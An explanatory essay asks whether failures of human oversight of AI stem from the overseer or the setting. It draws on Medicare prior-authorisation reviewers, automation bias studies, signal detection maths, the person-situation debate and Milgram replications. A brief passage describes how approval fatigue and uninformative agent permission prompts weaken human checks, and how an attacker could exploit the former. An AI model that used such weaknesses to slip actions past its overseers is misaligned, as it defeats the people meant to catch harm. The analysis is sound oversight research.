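# Does human oversight of AI fail because of the overseer or the setting?

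## What does an AI overseer do, and what counts as failing at it?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people watch what an AI system produces and step in before it does harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity that an organisation has to assign to someone, and that is effective only so far as it makes harm less likely or less severe. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. Oversight often fails, with people approving recommendations that a careful reader of the same file would have rejected. The fault may then lie with the overseer, the person who had to approve, reject or correct the recommendation before it took effect. Or it may lie with the setting, which is everything around that person that affects the decision, including workload, deadlines, incentives,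 colleagues, rules, the software and the way the AI presents its advice.

### One reviewer's job

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began a pilot called WISeR in January 2026. Patients in six states now need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, including knee arthroscopy and nerve stimulator implants. Private technology companies, which may use AI, review the requests. The *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal and confirm that the request fails Medicare's coverage criteria.

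That clinician is an overseer who decides whether to approve a refusal of treatment. A harmful recommendation here is a refusal of treatment that the criteria cover, and she catches it by rejecting the refusal. Her opposite mistake is to reject a sound refusal, after which Medicare pays for something it should not. Suppose the software marks a request for a nerve stimulator as failing because it finds no proof of earlier treatment in the file, but the proof is in a scanned letter on page forty. She has to find the letter, understand it and overrule the software.

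She does this under financial incentives and deadline pressure. The companies earn a share of the spending that refusals avert, which favours signing refusals. CMS also audits their decisions, cuts payments for inaccurate or late ones, and withholds or takes back the money when a patient wins on appeal. Hanson's Newsweek article of November 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, describes a letter in which CMS told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, against a limit of three. The correspondence does not establish that any patient lost necessary care, and the contractor blamed the strain of starting up. But any account of how carefully a reviewer reads a file should include a backlog of that size.

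Other overseers don't approve individual decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the field's usual terms to distinguish a person "in the loop", who approves each decision, from a person "on the loop", who watches a running system and intervenes on exceptions, and a person "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. In a hospital, a radiologist who corrects the AI's report on one patient is in the loop, while a safety officer who looks for a slow decline in the AI's accuracy across many patients is closer to being on the loop. Watching is harder in one respect, because nothing forces a decision at a particular moment. The watcher has to notice when to intervene, often after long stretches in which nothing happened, and Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poorly suited to sustained passive monitoring.

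Overseeing an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps on its own, combines the two jobs. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe users who answer the agent's requests for permission while also trying to follow its plan, choice of tools and intermediate results, which appear faster than anyone can read them. Such a user may approve every step correctly and still not notice what the steps are leading to.

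### Four explanations of one bad approval

Suppose the reviewer signs the refusal and nobody acts on the letter on page forty. This could have happened in at least four ways.

She may have been unable to tell. Perhaps she trained in dermatology and lacks the skill to judge a pain specialist's letter. Or perhaps the software showed her a one-line summary instead of the letter, in which case even an excellent pain specialist would have signed. The cause can therefore be the person, the setting or both. The setting's part is easy to see with coding agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and counted 31 in which the approval prompt told the user too little. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises any code in the script.

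The overseer may not have looked at the file. Carelessness can contribute to this, and so can a setting that gives her ninety files to clear by five o'clock. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. In 80 of the 290 incidents, users switched the prompts off, accepting the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session.

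Or she read the letter, saw that it contradicted the software, and deferred to the software anyway. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a review by the EU's data protection supervisor, gives two reasons why people do this. They feel unqualified to challenge a system that handles specialised data, and they fear the consequences if they override it and it later proves right. The self-doubt comes at least partly from the overseer herself, while the fear depends mostly on how her employer treats mistakes.

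The woman in the previous example objected but had no power to refuse. Client advisers in Polish job centres had formal authority to change the results of an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support between 2014 and 2019. But according to EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. This failure was almost entirely due to the setting. A braver adviser might have defied the manager, but more skill or closer attention would not have helped.

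In all four stories, the log records an approval. Gaube and colleagues offer a checklist that helps to tell them apart. It covers whether overseers have the right information, detect it, interpret it correctly and are able to act on it, and whether any intervention is feasible at that point. But they count both authority and willingness as part of being able to act. An employer grants authority, while willingness depends at least partly on the overseer, so anyone dividing responsibility between employer and overseer has to split that category.

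"The person" also covers three things: dispositions, skills and passing states. A disposition is a lasting tendency, such as conscientiousness or readiness to trust machines. A skill is something a person has learned to do, in this case reading a specialist's letter. A passing state is a temporary condition, such as tiredness. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, borrow the idea of an operator's "functional state", a capacity that varies within the same individual. An employer can select for a disposition and train a skill, but a state often results from the rota. If the reviewer missed the letter because she was in the eleventh hour of a shift, she failed because of a personal state that the setting caused.

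### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or its silence, over other evidence. It produces errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it. Our reviewer makes an error of commission when she signs the refusal. She would make an error of omission if the software failed to flag that half the file belonged to another patient and she didn't notice.

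The psychologist Linda Skitka tested both with 80 students on a simplified flight simulator, in a study she describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 of the same events for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

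The result for omissions is clearer evidence of the aid's effect, since both groups faced identical events and only the aid differed. The figure for commissions has no such comparison, because students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow. The aid did help overall, as students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 without it. An organisation that looked only at the total would have been right to buy the aid, but it would also have introduced a new type of error, in which people follow the aid's wrong instructions.

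Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues supplied the missing comparison in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017). They asked 120 medical students to prescribe for nine invented patients, each with one dangerous item on the list of medicines. With no computer alerts, the students missed the dangerous item in 49% of cases. Correct alerts cut that to 8%. When the system gave no alert about the dangerous medicine and a false alarm about a safe one, students missed the danger in 78% of cases and withheld the safe medicine in 64%, compared with 7% without alerts. Students had access to a standard drug reference throughout and instructions to check it.

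Lyell and colleagues also note earlier research in which some people viewed all the information they needed without taking it in, and still made errors of commission. So "did not look" and "looked but deferred" overlap, and a record of which pages the reviewer opened would not fully separate them.

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many similar requests for approval. It requires repetition, whereas automation bias can occur on the first case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Users get used to confirmation prompts and start to approve them without scrutiny, so the prompts no longer work as a check. An attacker could exploit this by arranging for many harmless requests to come before the harmful one.

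It also makes approvals harder to interpret. Some permission systems use a person's past approvals to predict what that person would allow. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that a long run of approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A system that learned from such a run would loosen its controls for people who had stopped reading the requests.

### Ability and suspicion are different things

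Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, offers a way to measure some of this. In this model, each recommendation seems more or less suspicious to the overseer, and she rejects any that exceed a certain level of suspicion. Harmful recommendations seem more suspicious on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. Two numbers describe her judgments. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes the first, sensitivity or d', as the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. If d' is 0, she cannot tell harmful recommendations from sound ones. The second, the decision threshold or c, is how suspicious a recommendation must seem before she rejects it, measured from the midpoint between the two averages.

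If suspicion has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread in both groups, two formulas follow, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

- Catch rate, the share of harmful recommendations she rejects: Φ(d'/2 − c)
- False rejection rate, the share of sound recommendations she rejects: Φ(−d'/2 − c)

Suppose an overseer with d' = 2 reviews 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them harmful. At c = 0, her catch rate is Φ(1), or 84%, and her false rejection rate is Φ(−1), or 16%. Her manager then complains about delays, and she starts to demand more evidence before rejecting, which moves her to c = 1. Her catch rate falls to Φ(0), or 50%, and her false rejection rate falls to Φ(−2), or 2.3%.

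| Overseer | Harmful caught (of 20) | Sound wrongly rejected (of 980) | Override rate | Decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d' = 2, c = 0 | 17 | 155 | 17.2% | 84% |
| d' = 2, c = 1 | 10 | 22 | 3.2% | 97% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 98% |
| Never errs | 20 | 0 | 2.0% | 100% |

Her ability is the same in the first two rows, but anyone who saw only that she used to catch 17 and now catches 10 might conclude that she had become worse at her job and retrain her. Pressure to approve can cause the same drop as a loss of ability. Accuracy doesn't separate the two either, since it rises as she catches less, and the overseer who approves everything has higher accuracy than she does in both rows. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study that used language models as the overseers, also notes that accuracy may change because an overseer gets better at telling good cases from bad or because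 the overseer's level of suspicion shifts, and that these call for opposite remedies.

False rejections distinguish the two. A less able overseer with d' = 1 and c = 0.5 would also catch 10, but she would wrongly reject 155, compared with 22 for the pressured one. An auditor who knows the catch rate and the false rejection rate can invert the formulas to find d' and c. d' is z(catch rate) minus z(false rejection rate), and c is minus half the sum of those two z values, where z converts a percentage to its position on the normal curve.

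The best threshold depends on how common harmful recommendations are and how bad each kind of mistake is, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out. In the example, sound recommendations outnumber harmful ones 49 to 1. If approving a harmful recommendation is 49 times as bad as rejecting a sound one, c = 0 is best. If it is about 6.6 times as bad, c = 1 is best. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the best threshold is nearly 2, and the ideal overseer lets 17 of the 20 harmful recommendations through. An employer who penalises delay and never hears about missed harms changes how bad each mistake is for the overseer, but not for the patient.

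The distinction between d' and c does not match the distinction between person and setting. A prompt that hides the relevant letter lowers d' for everybody, and a suspicious temperament lowers c in any office. Inattention changes both. Suppose the overseer with d' = 2 and c = 0 reads half the files and signs the rest unread. She catches about 8 and wrongly rejects about 78. The backward calculation then gives d' = 1.2 and c = 0.8, which makes her look less able and less suspicious than she is. An adviser whose manager forbids changes has a catch rate of zero, whatever her sensitivity.

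### What a low override rate can prove

Organisations usually know their override rate, the share of all recommendations that overseers reject, because they only have to count rejections. But the rate does not show how well overseers tell harmful recommendations from sound ones. Critics often read a low rate as a sign of rubber-stamping, yet in the example the overseer who never errs rejects just 2% of files. Someone who rejected 2% at random would have the same rate and would catch, on average, fewer than one of the 20 harmful recommendations. A high rate is no more reassuring, since at c = 0 about nine in ten rejections are mistakes.

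The override rate becomes useful once the share of recommendations that are harmful is known. Overseers cannot catch more harmful recommendations than they reject, so the catch rate can be no higher than the override rate divided by the harmful share. If 2% of recommendations are harmful and overseers reject 0.5%, they catch a quarter of the harmful ones at most, which is a failure by any definition. If only 0.1% are harmful, overseers who reject 0.5% could be catching all of them. The harmful share is usually unknown, so auditors may plant known harmful recommendations, called seeded cases, among the real ones.

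## What did psychologists learn from arguing over persons and situations?

Seeded cases can show that an overseer misses half the harmful recommendations that reach her, but not whether someone else at her desk would have missed them too. Psychologists argued over the general form of this problem for more than two decades in the person-situation debate. Walter Mischel, an American psychologist, started the debate in 1968 with his book *Personality and Assessment*.

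Much of the argument was about how to interpret one statistic, the correlation. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two things vary together, on a scale from −1 to 1. For example, r is positive if reviewers who score higher on a conscientiousness test tend to catch more harmful recommendations, and about 0 if their scores are unrelated to how many they catch.

### Mischel's argument

Mischel began with the view, common among researchers of the time, that a trait was a broad disposition that showed directly in behaviour. On this view, a boy who was more outgoing than his friends at dinner should also be more outgoing than them on the playing field. All the boys might be more outgoing at dinner, but their rank order should stay roughly the same.

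His next premise was that people's behavior isn't consistent across situations. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) describes an early study behind this claim. Theodore Newcomb kept daily records of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp, including how much each boy talked at table and how often he played alone. Newcomb published the results in 1929, and the average correlation across situations was only about .14. The finding shocked him, and he eventually became a social psychologist.

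Personality tests did little better at predicting what people would do. Mischel proposed the name "personality coefficient" for the correlation of .20 to .30 that researchers kept finding between a trait measured by questionnaire and behaviour measured another way. Funder (2009), who defended traits in the debate, notes in *Persons, behaviors and situations* that Mischel did not apply this limit to correlations between two questionnaires, which are often much higher. The psychologist Richard Nisbett later raised the limit to .40.

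Mischel concluded that broad traits were too crude to describe how finely people adjust to their circumstances. Many readers thought he was making a stronger claim. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a chapter of Funder's textbook, describes that claim as saying that traits predict behaviour poorly, so situations must matter more, and therefore personality testing is a waste of time and everyday judgments of character are mostly wrong. Mischel rejected this reading. In 2004 he wrote that his main message had been that psychologists must include the situation in their account of personality, and he thought the long fight over whether the person or the situation explained more variance had been futile.

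The first inference in the stronger version is mistaken. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that a straight-line prediction accounts for, so a trait with r = .30 accounts for 9%. The other 91% includes the effects of unmeasured traits, measurement error and luck, as well as the situation. Low correlations are also normal when behaviour has many causes, as Funder points out. If n independent causes contribute equally to an outcome, each correlates with it at 1/√n, which is .50 for four causes and .30 for eleven. So a trait that correlates at only .30 with catching harmful recommendations could still matter as much as any other single cause.

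### Averaging over many occasions

Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that single acts are a poor measure of a person. A person's behavior on one occasion depends on mood, circumstances and chance. Over many occasions these influences tend to cancel out, and the person's usual behavior becomes clearer.

Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, tested this with everyday feelings. They gave 42 students watches with alarms that went off at two random times a day for six weeks. At each alarm, the students rated how they felt and noted what they were doing and whether they had company. Single reports were rarely very consistent with one another, but averages were much steadier, with three-week correlations of .79 for pleasant feelings and .81 for unpleasant ones. Feelings may be more consistent than behaviour,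 though. Diener and Larsen saw reason to expect this difference because each situation rewards and punishes different acts.

A formula called Spearman-Brown, which is over a century old, gives the benefit of averaging. If behaviour on one occasion correlates at r with behaviour on another, then the average of k occasions correlates with the average of k similar occasions at:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

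Newcomb's correlation of .14 between single situations becomes .77 when behavior is averaged over 21 situations. Boys who looked almost unpredictable from one situation to the next would have differed quite reliably in their average behavior. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, agree that averages can correlate very highly as long as the correlations between single situations are above zero.

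The same formula shows how much evidence an employer would need about an overseer. Suppose that catching one harmful recommendation correlates at .10 with catching another. Each reviewer would have to see 36 harmful recommendations before their catch rate correlated at .80 with their rate on another 36. If 2% of files are harmful, that takes about 1,800 files per reviewer. An employer with those records could say with some confidence which reviewers catch more. But the records would be little help in predicting who will miss a letter in one patient's file on a given day, which is what matters to that patient.

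A steady record can also reflect the setting rather than the person's character. Diener and Larsen distinguish stability, which is similar behaviour over time, from consistency, which is similar behaviour across situations. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors every month may do so because of who she is, or because she always works with the same software and the same backlog. More months of the same work won't show which explanation is right. That requires observing her in a different setting, or other reviewers in hers.

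### Are the effects of situations any larger?

Epstein had disputed how low the ceiling was on predicting behavior from personality. In 1983 Funder and his colleague Daniel Ozer asked whether situations predicted behavior any better. Comparison was hard because personality psychologists usually reported correlations, while social psychologists usually reported differences between experimental groups. Funder and Ozer therefore converted the results of some classic experiments into correlations.

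Ignoring the signs, which only show direction, W. W. Norton gives their figures as .36 for the effect of an incentive on attitude change, and .38 and .39 for the effects on helping of the number of bystanders and of being in a hurry. The researchers also converted results from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give a victim what they believed were electric shocks. The effect on obedience was .42 for isolating the victim and .36 for having the experimenter close by. Psychologists had cited these experiments as proof of the power of situations, yet the effects were about as large as the ceiling that supposedly showed how little traits matter.

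For a yes-or-no outcome in two groups of equal size, the conversion takes one line. If p1 and p2 are the rates in the two groups and p is their mean, then:

r = (p1 − p2) / (2√(p(1 − p)))

This is the ordinary correlation, with one group coded as 1 and the other as 0. Group membership then has a standard deviation of ½, the outcome has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), and their covariance is (p1 − p2)/4. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the formula.

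In Milgram's experiments, 65% of people obeyed to the end when the victim was in another room and 30% when they had to touch him, which gives r = .35. A correlation of .30 between a trait and a behavior looks similar when expressed as percentages. If we split a population in half by the trait, 65% of the high half will show the behavior, compared with 35% of the low half.

| Comparison | Rates | r |
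|---|---|---|
| Milgram: obeyed with a remote victim, or with one they had to touch | 65% and 30% | .35 |
| Trait at Mischel's ceiling: high half, low half | 65% and 35% | .30 |
| Lyell and colleagues: missed a dangerous medicine with misleading software, or with none | 78% and 49% | .30 |
| Lyell and colleagues: withheld a safe medicine after a false alarm, or with no alerts | 64% and 7% | .60 |
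| Invented case: approved a harmful recommendation in a bad office, or in a good one | 4% and 2% | .06 |

The two rows from the prescribing experiment are approximate because they treat each prescription as a separate observation and the two sets as equal in size. They still show that the effect of the setting can vary within a single experiment. In the last row, the bad office doubles the rate of harm, but r is only .06 because r stays small when an outcome is rare in both groups. Someone who relied on r to decide whether the office needed fixing would probably leave it alone.

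The 65-to-35 display also slightly overstates how well traits predict behaviour, because it gives the trait and the behaviour only two values each. If both follow a bell curve, r = .30 means that somebody in the top half on the trait has about a 60% chance of being in the top half on the behaviour. Mõttus, in *Does a Correlation Say Anything About an Individual?*, uses three levels instead of two and concludes that most people who are high on one variable are not high on the other, even when the two have a sizeable correlation across a population. A recruiter who uses a test with r = .30 to hire hundreds of reviewers should get a somewhat better workforce, but the test would be a poor reason to trust or distrust any one of them.

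Famous experiments are also not typical. In 2003 Richard, Bond and Stokes-Zoota combined results from across social psychology and found a mean effect of r = .21, with a standard deviation of .15, so about two-thirds of effects fell between .06 and .36. W. W. Norton presents the mean as the typical effect of a situation. That isn't quite right, because the review also covered differences between kinds of people, such as women smiling more than men (.23). Still, such a small average is hard to explain if situations generally overwhelm dispositions.

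None of this proves that persons and situations matter equally. The size of a situation's effect depends on how different the experimenter makes the two conditions, and a trait correlation depends on how varied the people in the sample are. Funder and Ozer's comparison does refute the claim that a correlation of .30 or .40 is too small to matter, since anyone who dismisses traits on that ground has to dismiss Milgram's findings as well.

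### Stable patterns of change

Averaging a person's behavior across situations hides how it changes between them. Two reviewers might each reject 3% of recommendations. One readily overrules the software unless a senior doctor has endorsed its advice, while the other trusts the software but challenges doctors. Although their override rates are the same, an employer who moved them between teams would get very different results.

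Mischel and Shoda argue that such "if-then" patterns are part of personality. Their main evidence comes from another summer camp, where observers watched each child, aged 7 to 13, for an average of 167 hours over six weeks. They recorded how each child behaved in five situations: when another child teased or provoked them, when another child approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised them, warned them or gave them time out. The researchers then measured how far each child departed from the norm for each situation, to remove differences that most children share, such as being more aggressive when teased than when praised.

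If the remaining ups and downs were just noise, the correlation between a child's profiles in two separate sets of observations should average zero. It averaged .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for friendly, helpful talk. One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than most when a peer was friendly. A second child was at their most aggressive when peers were friendly.

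The patterns are real but weaker than overall differences between people. Funder cites a 2008 study by Fournier, Moskowitz and Zuroff in which people's general levels of behaviour had a stability of about .80 and their individual patterns only about .30. Part of the gap is statistical, because a pattern is what remains after subtracting the person's average, and measurement error makes up a larger share of that remainder. Funder also doubted that anyone had yet shown the patterns to be useful, whereas traits had long been shown to predict outcomes in people's lives. The children's camp treated behaviour problems, so its figures may not apply to adults in an office.

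William Fleeson proposed a different way to combine stability with change, treating a trait as a distribution of short-lived states. *Does Intraindividual Variability of Personality States Improve Perspective Taking?* explains that a state has the same content as a trait but lasts for less time, so a careless person can be conscientious for half an hour. *How Stable, Really?* describes studies in which Fleeson and Gallagher had people repeatedly rate their own behaviour over the past half hour. Behaviour varied more within one person than between people, yet people's trait scores still predicted how they behaved overall. According to *Investigating the association between social interactions and personality states dynamics*, earlier work found that the two kinds of variation were about equal and that the centre of each person's distribution stayed stable from week to week.

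People also differ in how much their performance varies, which an average catch rate doesn't show. A reviewer who always catches about 60% has the same average as one who swings between 95% on good days and 25% on bad ones. The second reviewer's employer has more to gain from finding out what happens on the bad days.

### Do strong situations mute traits?

If people vary this much with circumstances, some circumstances might leave no room for personality at all. A strong situation has cues so clear and binding that most people act alike in it. Bold and cautious drivers both stop at a red light, but at a yellow light the cautious ones brake and the bold ones accelerate. Mischel gave the idea its modern form in 1973, when he argued that a situation is powerful if everyone reads it the same way, expects the same response to be appropriate, and has enough incentive and the skill to give it.

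Organisational psychologists have since divided the strength of a situation at work into four parts: how clear the requirements are, whether they agree with one another, how far they limit a worker's freedom to decide, and how serious the consequences of the decision are. The Polish job centres where managers prohibited changes to the algorithm's results were strong situations at least in limiting workers' freedom. A reviewer told to "use your judgment" on ninety files by five o'clock is in a weaker situation, because she has to decide whether speed or care comes first, and her conscientiousness may then make a large difference.

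According to trait activation theory, which the psychologist Robert Tett developed with colleagues, people show a trait only when something in the situation gives them occasion to. A reviewer whose manager never objects to anything has no occasion to show courage in the face of authority. A setting can therefore place few constraints on behavior and still reveal little about a particular trait.

The evidence that strong situations reduce the influence of personality traits is mixed. A 2009 meta-analysis by Meyer, Dalal and Bonaccio found that conscientiousness predicted job performance better in occupations where situations were typically weak. But occupations also differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot establish that situational strength caused the difference. Smithikrai (2008) found that the link between personality and misconduct at work was also stronger in weaker situations,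 but Maaß and Ziegler (2017) found that the strength of situational cues did not change how far narcissism led to self-promotion. Cooper and Withey (2009) argued that researchers too often took the hypothesis for granted instead of testing it. The effect probably exists for some traits and some kinds of constraint, but the evidence does not justify assuming that a strict procedure makes the choice of overseer irrelevant.

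Even a clear drop in the correlation can mislead. Suppose 98% of drivers stop at the red light and every driver who runs it comes from the bolder half. The correlation between boldness and running the light is then only r = .14, because almost nobody runs it. An employer might see a similar figure for reviewers and conclude that personality no longer matters, even though all the remaining harm came from one kind of person.

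A situation can also change people's behaviour a lot without making them behave alike. When Milgram's victim was in another room, 65% obeyed to the end and 35% refused. A yes-or-no behaviour varies most when people split evenly, so this was close to the most variation possible. It was therefore not a strong situation by the technical definition, and it left plenty of room for differences between people to matter.

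### Why persons have no fixed share of the variance

Psychologists spent much of the debate asking what percentage of behaviour comes from the person. That percentage has no fixed value, because it depends on how much the people and the settings in the sample differ. The same applies to how much of the variation in catch rates comes from overseers and how much from their settings.

The share of variance that persons account for depends on how much both the people and the settings vary. Suppose reviewers' catch rates differ with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points because of who they are, and 5 points because of where they work. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so persons contribute 100 and settings 25, and persons account for 100/125, or 80%. If the same reviewers worked in more varied offices, so that settings differed with a standard deviation of 20 points, settings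 would contribute 400 and the persons' share would fall to 100/500, or 20%. Careful hiring can have a similar effect. If an employer in the first example hired only similar people, reducing the persons' standard deviation to 5, their share would fall to 50% in the same offices.

These sums assume that each setting raises or lowers everyone's catch rate by the same amount (no interaction), that chance plays no part (no noise), and that careful and careless reviewers are spread evenly over the offices.

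The share of variance attributed to lasting differences between people also depends on what researchers measure. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* attributes 54% to 67% of the variance in people's experiences to these differences, but 31% to 55% of the variance in their behaviours. In *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, which followed people through their ordinary lives, the share was 48% to 58% for states such as extraversion and 11% to 25% for how people perceived their situations.

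If we drop the assumption of no interaction, persons can account for none of the variance even when it matters who works where. Suppose Anna catches 80% of harmful recommendations in a quiet office and 40% in a rushed one, while Ben catches 60% in both. Their averages are identical, so a standard analysis attributes 0% of the variance to persons, 50% to settings and 50% to the interaction. Yet putting Ben instead of Anna in the rushed office raises the catch rate there by 20 points.

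People also choose and change their settings. A careful reviewer takes longer over each file, so her backlog grows and she works under more pressure than a colleague who approves every file. If she then catches a smaller share of errors, her disposition helped create the setting that caused the drop, and there is no obvious way to divide the drop between the two.

An employer deciding what to do needs to know how many points the catch rate would rise if she halved the backlog or if she hired differently, what each change would cost, and how many false rejections it would add. She doesn't need to divide the variance between reviewers and offices. The estimates she needs would still depend on her current reviewers and offices, but unlike a share of variance, she could use them to work out what she would get for her money.

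## Which famous experiments on social pressure have held up?

An employer who wants to know how much a better office would raise the catch rate needs experiments that randomly assign people to different settings. Psychologists ran the best-known experiments of this kind between the 1950s and the 1970s. Researchers have replicated some of the findings in several countries. Other findings rest on a few dozen people, or on events that the original reports described misleadingly.

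### Milgram's obedience experiments

Between August 1961 and May 1962, Stanley Milgram recruited members of the public for what he called a study of learning at Yale University. A rigged draw made each participant the "teacher". One actor played the "learner" and another played the experimenter. The teacher tested the learner on word pairs and gave him an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time along a row of 30, from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake. *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies* (Russell, 2024) lists the four standard prompts the experimenter had for a teacher who hesitated, in order from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". Milgram counted people as obedient if they went up to 450 volts.

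In the first condition of Milgram's obedience experiments, the learner sat in another room and 26 of 40 participants obeyed. Textbooks cite this 65% rate, but Milgram ran 23 conditions. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled the 21 in which obeying meant raising the shocks to 450 volts. Of the 740 participants in those conditions, 43.6% obeyed, and the rate varied widely between conditions.

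| Condition | Obeyed to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else presses the switch while the participant reads the questions | 37 of 40 |
| Two other "teachers" urge the participant to obey | 29 of 40 |
| Learner in another room, no cries | 26 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and can only be phoned | 9 of 40 |
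| Two experimenters give opposite instructions | 4 of 20 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two other "teachers" refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |

Haslam and colleagues coded 14 features of Milgram's conditions and found that eight independently predicted obedience. The strongest predictor was whether the experimenter told people to increase the shocks. The prestige of the setting made no reliable difference. Textbooks often report that obedience fell when Milgram moved from Yale to a dingy office in Bridgeport, where 19 of 40 people obeyed, but with 40 people per condition, a gap of that size can easily arise by chance. When Milgram repeated one condition with the same script and different actors, the number who obeyed fell from 26 to 20.

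The 65% obedience rate also depended heavily on the experiment's design. Russell describes how Milgram adjusted the procedure in pilot studies to get a high rate, because he thought a low one would surprise nobody. When he put a solid wall between teacher and learner, almost everyone continued to the maximum voltage. He couldn't measure differences between people that way, so he had the learner kick the wall at 300 and 315 volts to give them a reason to stop. How far the rate moved when Milgram changed one detail is more useful than the 65% itself, which is not an estimate of the share of people who obey orders.

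Even those comparisons are imperfect, because the experimenter often departed from his script and, according to Russell, departed further as the months went on. In the condition with female participants, he told one woman 26 times to continue. Differences between early and late conditions may therefore be partly due to the experimenter pushing harder. But this is unlikely to explain a range from 1 in 40 to 37 in 40.

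### Replications that stop at 150 volts

Ethics committees no longer allow Milgram's full procedure, so Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, stopped at 150 volts, the point where Milgram's learner first demanded to be let out. In the condition that Burger copied, 26 of the 33 participants who went past that point continued to the maximum voltage. Burger found that 70% of his participants were ready to go past it, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's. If the same proportion of them had then continued to the maximum, about 55% would have obeyed fully. That is lower than Milgram's 65%, but chance could account for the difference.

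Burger also had some participants watch another "teacher" refuse first. Econlib (2017) quotes his conclusion that this "had no apparent effect on obedience levels". In Milgram's experiment, nearly all participants stopped when two others refused. The results may differ because Burger used only one refuser, who also quit early, before the learner had made any demands.

*Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* (Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues, 2017) reports that 90% of 80 participants in Poland pressed all ten switches, up to 150 volts. Reaching 150 volts is much easier than reaching Milgram's 450, so the figure is not evidence that people have become more obedient since the 1960s. Some later versions are easier still. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) spared participants stress by leaving out the learner's final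 demand to be released, the point at which many of Milgram's participants had stopped.

That experiment also tested whether a bond with the learner reduces obedience. Half the participants first spent about eight minutes teaching him the syllables they would later test him on. Of these, 77.5% pressed all ten switches, compared with 90% of those who only tested him. With 40 people in each group, the difference was not statistically significant. Those who had taught him also needed more prompting, and that difference was significant, so the bond probably had some effect.

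Milgram's main finding is among the best replicated in social psychology. Niemi, Machery and Doris count 20 replications from around the world, some of them loose, in *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism* (Scientific American). In one, participants followed instructions to upset job applicants until the applicants failed a test and lost the job. In *Doubting the power of prestige*, Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025) varied where the study took place and how the experimenter justified it, and found that obedience stayed close to Milgram's level.

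### Did participants believe the shocks were real?

Replicating Milgram's experiment does not show why people behaved as they did. If they went to 450 volts because they had guessed that the learner was acting, Milgram measured how willing people are to play along with a strange experiment.

Gina Perry and colleagues made this case in 2020 using 656 questionnaires from Milgram's archive. Their main result, reported in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019), was that people who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter. Another team listened to recordings of interviews held straight after the sessions. According to the British Psychological Society, 72% of the 46 obedient participants in that sample said at some point that the learner had not really been harmed.

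Niemi, Machery and Doris also looked at Milgram's data and concluded that obedient and disobedient people reported very similar levels of belief. This conflicts with Perry's finding less than it seems to. In his 1974 book, Milgram reported that 62.5% of the defiant participants and 47.9% of the obedient ones had "fully believed" in the shocks. Adding those who thought the shocks were probably real raises the figures to 85% and 74%. So believers were more likely to defy, as Perry found, but most of the obedient participants also thought they were probably hurting someone. The correlation between full belief and defiance is only about .15.

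Participants who obeyed also had a motive to misremember what they had believed. They answered after learning that the shocks were fake, and it is more comfortable to say "I suspected it all along" than "I thought I was torturing him".

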